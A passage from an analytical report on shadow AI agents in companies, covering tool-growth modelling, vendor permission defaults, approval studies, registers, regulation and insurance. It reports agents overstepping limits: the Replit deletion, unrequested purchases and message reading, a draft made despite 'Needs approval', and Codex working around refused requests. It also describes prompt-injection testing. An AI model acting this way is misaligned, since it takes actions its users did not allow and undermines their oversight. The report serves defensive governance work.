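- *X*, the number of unapproved tools that agents have created, including scripts and automations
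- *A*, the number of employees who use an unapproved agent
- *ρ*, the number of new tools per agent user each month
- *δ*, the share of existing tools that disappears each month, because the organisation removes them or people abandon them
- *φ*, the share of existing tools that are themselves agents
- *σ*, the number of further tools that each of those creates in a month without a person's involvement

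The number of tools next month is then (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X* + *ρA*. If *σφ* is greater than *δ*, existing tools give rise to new ones faster than tools disappear, and the number grows exponentially even if no more employees take up agents. If *σφ* is smaller than *δ*, the number eventually settles at *ρA* / (*δ* − *σφ*).

Canale and Soulis work through a case in which each agent user creates half a tool a month and *σφ* is 0.10. For a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, all using agents, the table shows the results at different removal rates. The rows for 5% and 15% are from their example, and the other two apply the same formula.

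| Share of tools that disappears each month | Long-run result for 1,000 employees |
|---|---|
| 5% | Exponential growth, doubling about every 14 months |
| 10% | Steady growth of 500 tools a month |
| 15% | Settles at 10,000 tools |
| 60% | Settles at 1,000 tools |

If 15% of tools disappear each month, the 1,500 lost balance the 500 that employees' agents add and the 1,000 that existing tools create. The company then has ten tools per employee, ten times the level that Canale and Soulis assume for older kinds of shadow IT. To return to that level through removal alone, it would have to remove 60% of its tools every month. It would do better to also reduce the number that agents create.

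Canale and Soulis chose the model's numbers to illustrate it, not from measurements. They know of no measurement of *σ* and don't claim that any organisation has passed the threshold. The exponential growth follows from the form of the equation, which has no upper limit, whereas a real company would run out of useful tasks or money for computing.

The closest evidence Canale and Soulis offer comes from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which analysed 177,436 tools for agents. They report that tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. The analysis used downloads as a rough guide to popularity, which count installations, not what agents went on to do. The increase suggests that people let agents do more, but it doesn't show that the things agents build go on to build others.

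In the model, an abandoned tool also counts as gone. But Token Security's unused chatbots still had their access, so for security purposes a tool should count until somebody removes its permissions. That would lower *δ* and make the threshold easier to cross. A company could start measuring this by checking a sample of its computers every month and recording whether a person or an agent created each new script and which old scripts still had working keys.

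## Can the measures that worked before be applied to AI agents?

Most of the measures that narrowed the gap in earlier waves have a counterpart for AI agents, and vendors and governments have already introduced several of them. There is very little evidence that these counterparts reduce harm. The table shows separately how far organisations use each measure and what is known about its effect.

| Measure | Who can apply it | Present use | Evidence of fewer incidents |
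|---|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults | Agent vendors | Standard in some coding agents | One vendor's study of its own product |
| Register and separate accounts | The organisation | About half lack a reliable list | No published comparison |
| Human approval of actions | Vendors and users | Common, but many users switch it off | Weak, as people approve many actions they should question |
| Approved AI tools | The organisation | Common for chatbots | No published comparison |
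| Government guidance | Security agencies | Published in May 2026 | None yet |

### Defaults

Two coding agents, which run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer, show how differently vendors set their defaults.

OpenAI limits the risk from its agent, Codex, mainly by confining it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default and runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that usually covers only the project's folder. It needs approval to go beyond these limits. A mistake can therefore ruin the project's files but should not affect the rest of the computer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that when the company uses Codex itself, the sandbox is compulsory, and Codex can reach expected websites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

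Claude Code, from the AI developer Anthropic, originally asked the user to approve every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions, so that a second AI model, instead of the user, checks actions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* shows that the default now applies on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health data. The checker blocks actions such as downloading and running code, or uploading to a company's own cloud storage before someone has listed that storage as trusted. If the checker gives no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. Administrators can turn auto mode off for their whole organisation.

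Many users had already abandoned Claude Code's original default of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all of them. Customers were much more willing to keep the default block on public cloud storage. That block doesn't affect a company with no files to publish, whereas prompts interrupt every user and so give everyone a reason to turn them off.

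Defaults for records and expiry are less protective. *Claude settings*, an unofficial guide, reports that Claude Code deletes the transcripts of inactive sessions after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. Capital One took 117 days to discover the theft of its data. A company that relied on those transcripts and took as long to discover a theft would have nothing left to examine.

Permissions can also outlast their purpose. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer. They found no way within the app to withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when reopened.

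### A test of automatic checking

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode rejected 89% of the same commands, and about 10% got past both.

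The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. But the low stakes don't explain the decline during a session, because they stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is the closest thing to evidence that a control on agents reduces incidents, but users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic did not report what share of all sessions it had flagged. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, these rates would imply serious harm in about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have no advantage.

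Unlike bots, agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will follow them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 720 such attacks, and none succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode's checker helps. About 6% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with a similar checker, which OpenAI updated soon afterwards.

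### Registers and separate accounts

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and keeping a register that links each identity to an authorised role. The directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, wrote the guidance with two US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, and with agencies in Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies advise organisations to compare the register regularly with the agents running, and to refuse access to any agent not on it. They also recommend replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is done.

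Suppose an agent with its own account issues a refund of $900 by mistake. An investigator could trace it like this:

1. The payment system's log names the account that issued the refund.
2. The register shows which agent uses that account, who is responsible for it and what it is allowed to do.
3. The agent's own log shows who requested the task and what the agent read before it acted.
4. If another agent passed on the task, a record of the handover leads back to the person who started it.

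As with office bots, the trail breaks at the first step if the agent signs in as an employee or shares an account.

Even with a complete trail, an investigator may not be able to tell what happened. A hidden instruction in a supplier's email could have made the agent issue the refund, even though neither its owner nor the person who requested the task wanted it. The payment log would look normal, because a trusted agent used its own account. To find the cause, the investigator would need to know what the agent had read, but the agencies warn that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find.

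A register also misses any agent that nobody enters. Refusing access to unregistered agents blocks a new agent with its own key, but not one that uses an employee's login, as agents on staff computers usually do. An agent can also create a helper that exists for ten minutes, which a monthly comparison would probably miss.

Organisations could give agents separate accounts now, but many treat agents less strictly than staff. Only 34% of the executives in Okta's survey said they always applied the same security controls to agents and other automated systems as to people. A register of agents would not have prevented the deletion at Replit, because the customer already knew about the agent and had told it not to change anything.

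### Asking for permission

Human approval should catch actions like that, if people consider each request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions the agent attempted went beyond the user's request, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

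| How the agent got permission | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so they may have differed from the others.

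The AI model in the study detected unrequested actions better than the participants did. It referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Automatically blocking every action the model referred would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions the user needed.

Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

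Software practitioners seem to find the prompts tiring too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the true level of care may be lower.

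But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the requests are probably harmless, and a user may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous. Still, people seem to pay more attention when a decision clearly matters.

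The agencies recommend requiring a person's approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Limiting approval to these actions would also give reviewers time to check each one carefully. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes 100 minutes, while checking the five most serious takes two and a half minutes.

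Commercial products don't make this easy. Michael and Roesner found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its permission was set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser.

Refusing an agent's request may not prevent the refused action either. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues rejected several requests from Codex, which then stopped sending them and continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

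### Approved tools

In Okta's survey, 52% of 492 office workers had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval. Asked why, 80% said it was easier to use their own account, 78% said their team already used the tool, 57% blamed a slow or difficult approval process, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. Only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval.

A good approved tool would remove some of these reasons, though it might not change a team's habits. In the study of Australian infrastructure operators, staff kept using public chatbots after their employers provided an alternative. Okta's question covered all AI tools, so it doesn't show how many people used unapproved agents. Providing an approved tool could still help more with agents than with chatbots, because the company can give an approved agent a separate account, limited access and a log.

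Approval also has to be quick. Amazon Web Services (AWS) interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some organisations still used review processes designed for six-month projects. When approval for a two-week experiment took a month, some teams stopped asking for it. AWS sells AI services and benefits from faster approval, but research on shadow IT found the same complaint about slow approval.

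Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, asks a few questions about each AI project, such as whether it uses personal data and whether a person must stay involved. The answers determine the project's risk level and controls. A company could use this method to approve low-risk projects within days and spend its reviewers' time on the rest. Neither AWS nor Okta measured whether quicker approval or better tools reduced unapproved use.

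### Guidance, law and insurance

CISA (2026) announced the agencies' joint guidance on 1 May. Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice to individuals in August after an incident. Yet the workers in Okta's survey were already giving AI tools access to email, cloud storage and customer databases.

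The guidance is long, has no deadlines and doesn't require anyone to report progress, unlike CISA's 2021 order on software flaws. CISA could write a similar order for agents that requires, for instance, each federal agency to list its agents by a set date and show how to stop them. But CISA would have more trouble checking compliance, because its internet scans can't detect an agent that works inside an agency's own systems.

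The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs and providing for human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. They may cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that files invoices, so many office agents would have been exempt even without the delay.

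Insurers could ask about agents as they now do about MFA, but some have sought to exclude the risk instead. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI losses from some policies. An exclusion gives the insured company a reason to prevent losses, because it bears more of them itself, but no guidance on how to do so. An insurer could do more by offering cover to companies that keep a register of their agents and have tested their ability to stop one. To set a fair price, it would need several years of claims data, and agents have not been in wide use for that long.

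### Whether strict controls defeat the purpose

Companies deploy agents to save time, and a control that interrupts the work every few seconds can cancel that benefit. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, employees who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the most productive programmers may also be the most eager to adopt it. Strict controls can also backfire. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were making its engineers more likely to skip the checks entirely.

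The best answer is to use limits that don't interrupt anyone. For example, Replit separates test databases from live ones, so an agent can experiment on the test copy without anyone approving each step. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, so a firm boundary can lead people to give an agent more freedom inside it. AWS advises setting such limits outside the agent, because it may misread or work around rules in its instructions. AWS also suggests starting with human approval and relaxing it as the agent proves reliable.

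Some protections also cover hidden use. If an employee installs Claude Code without telling anyone, Anthropic's automatic checker is still on by default, although the employee can turn it off and the company may never know.

This answer works less well for a general office assistant, which needs broad access to be useful. A company can still limit the steps that are hard to undo, for example by letting the assistant draft emails but not send them. This saves the employee most of the writing time and lets them catch mistakes, but they may start sending drafts unread after a few hundred good ones.
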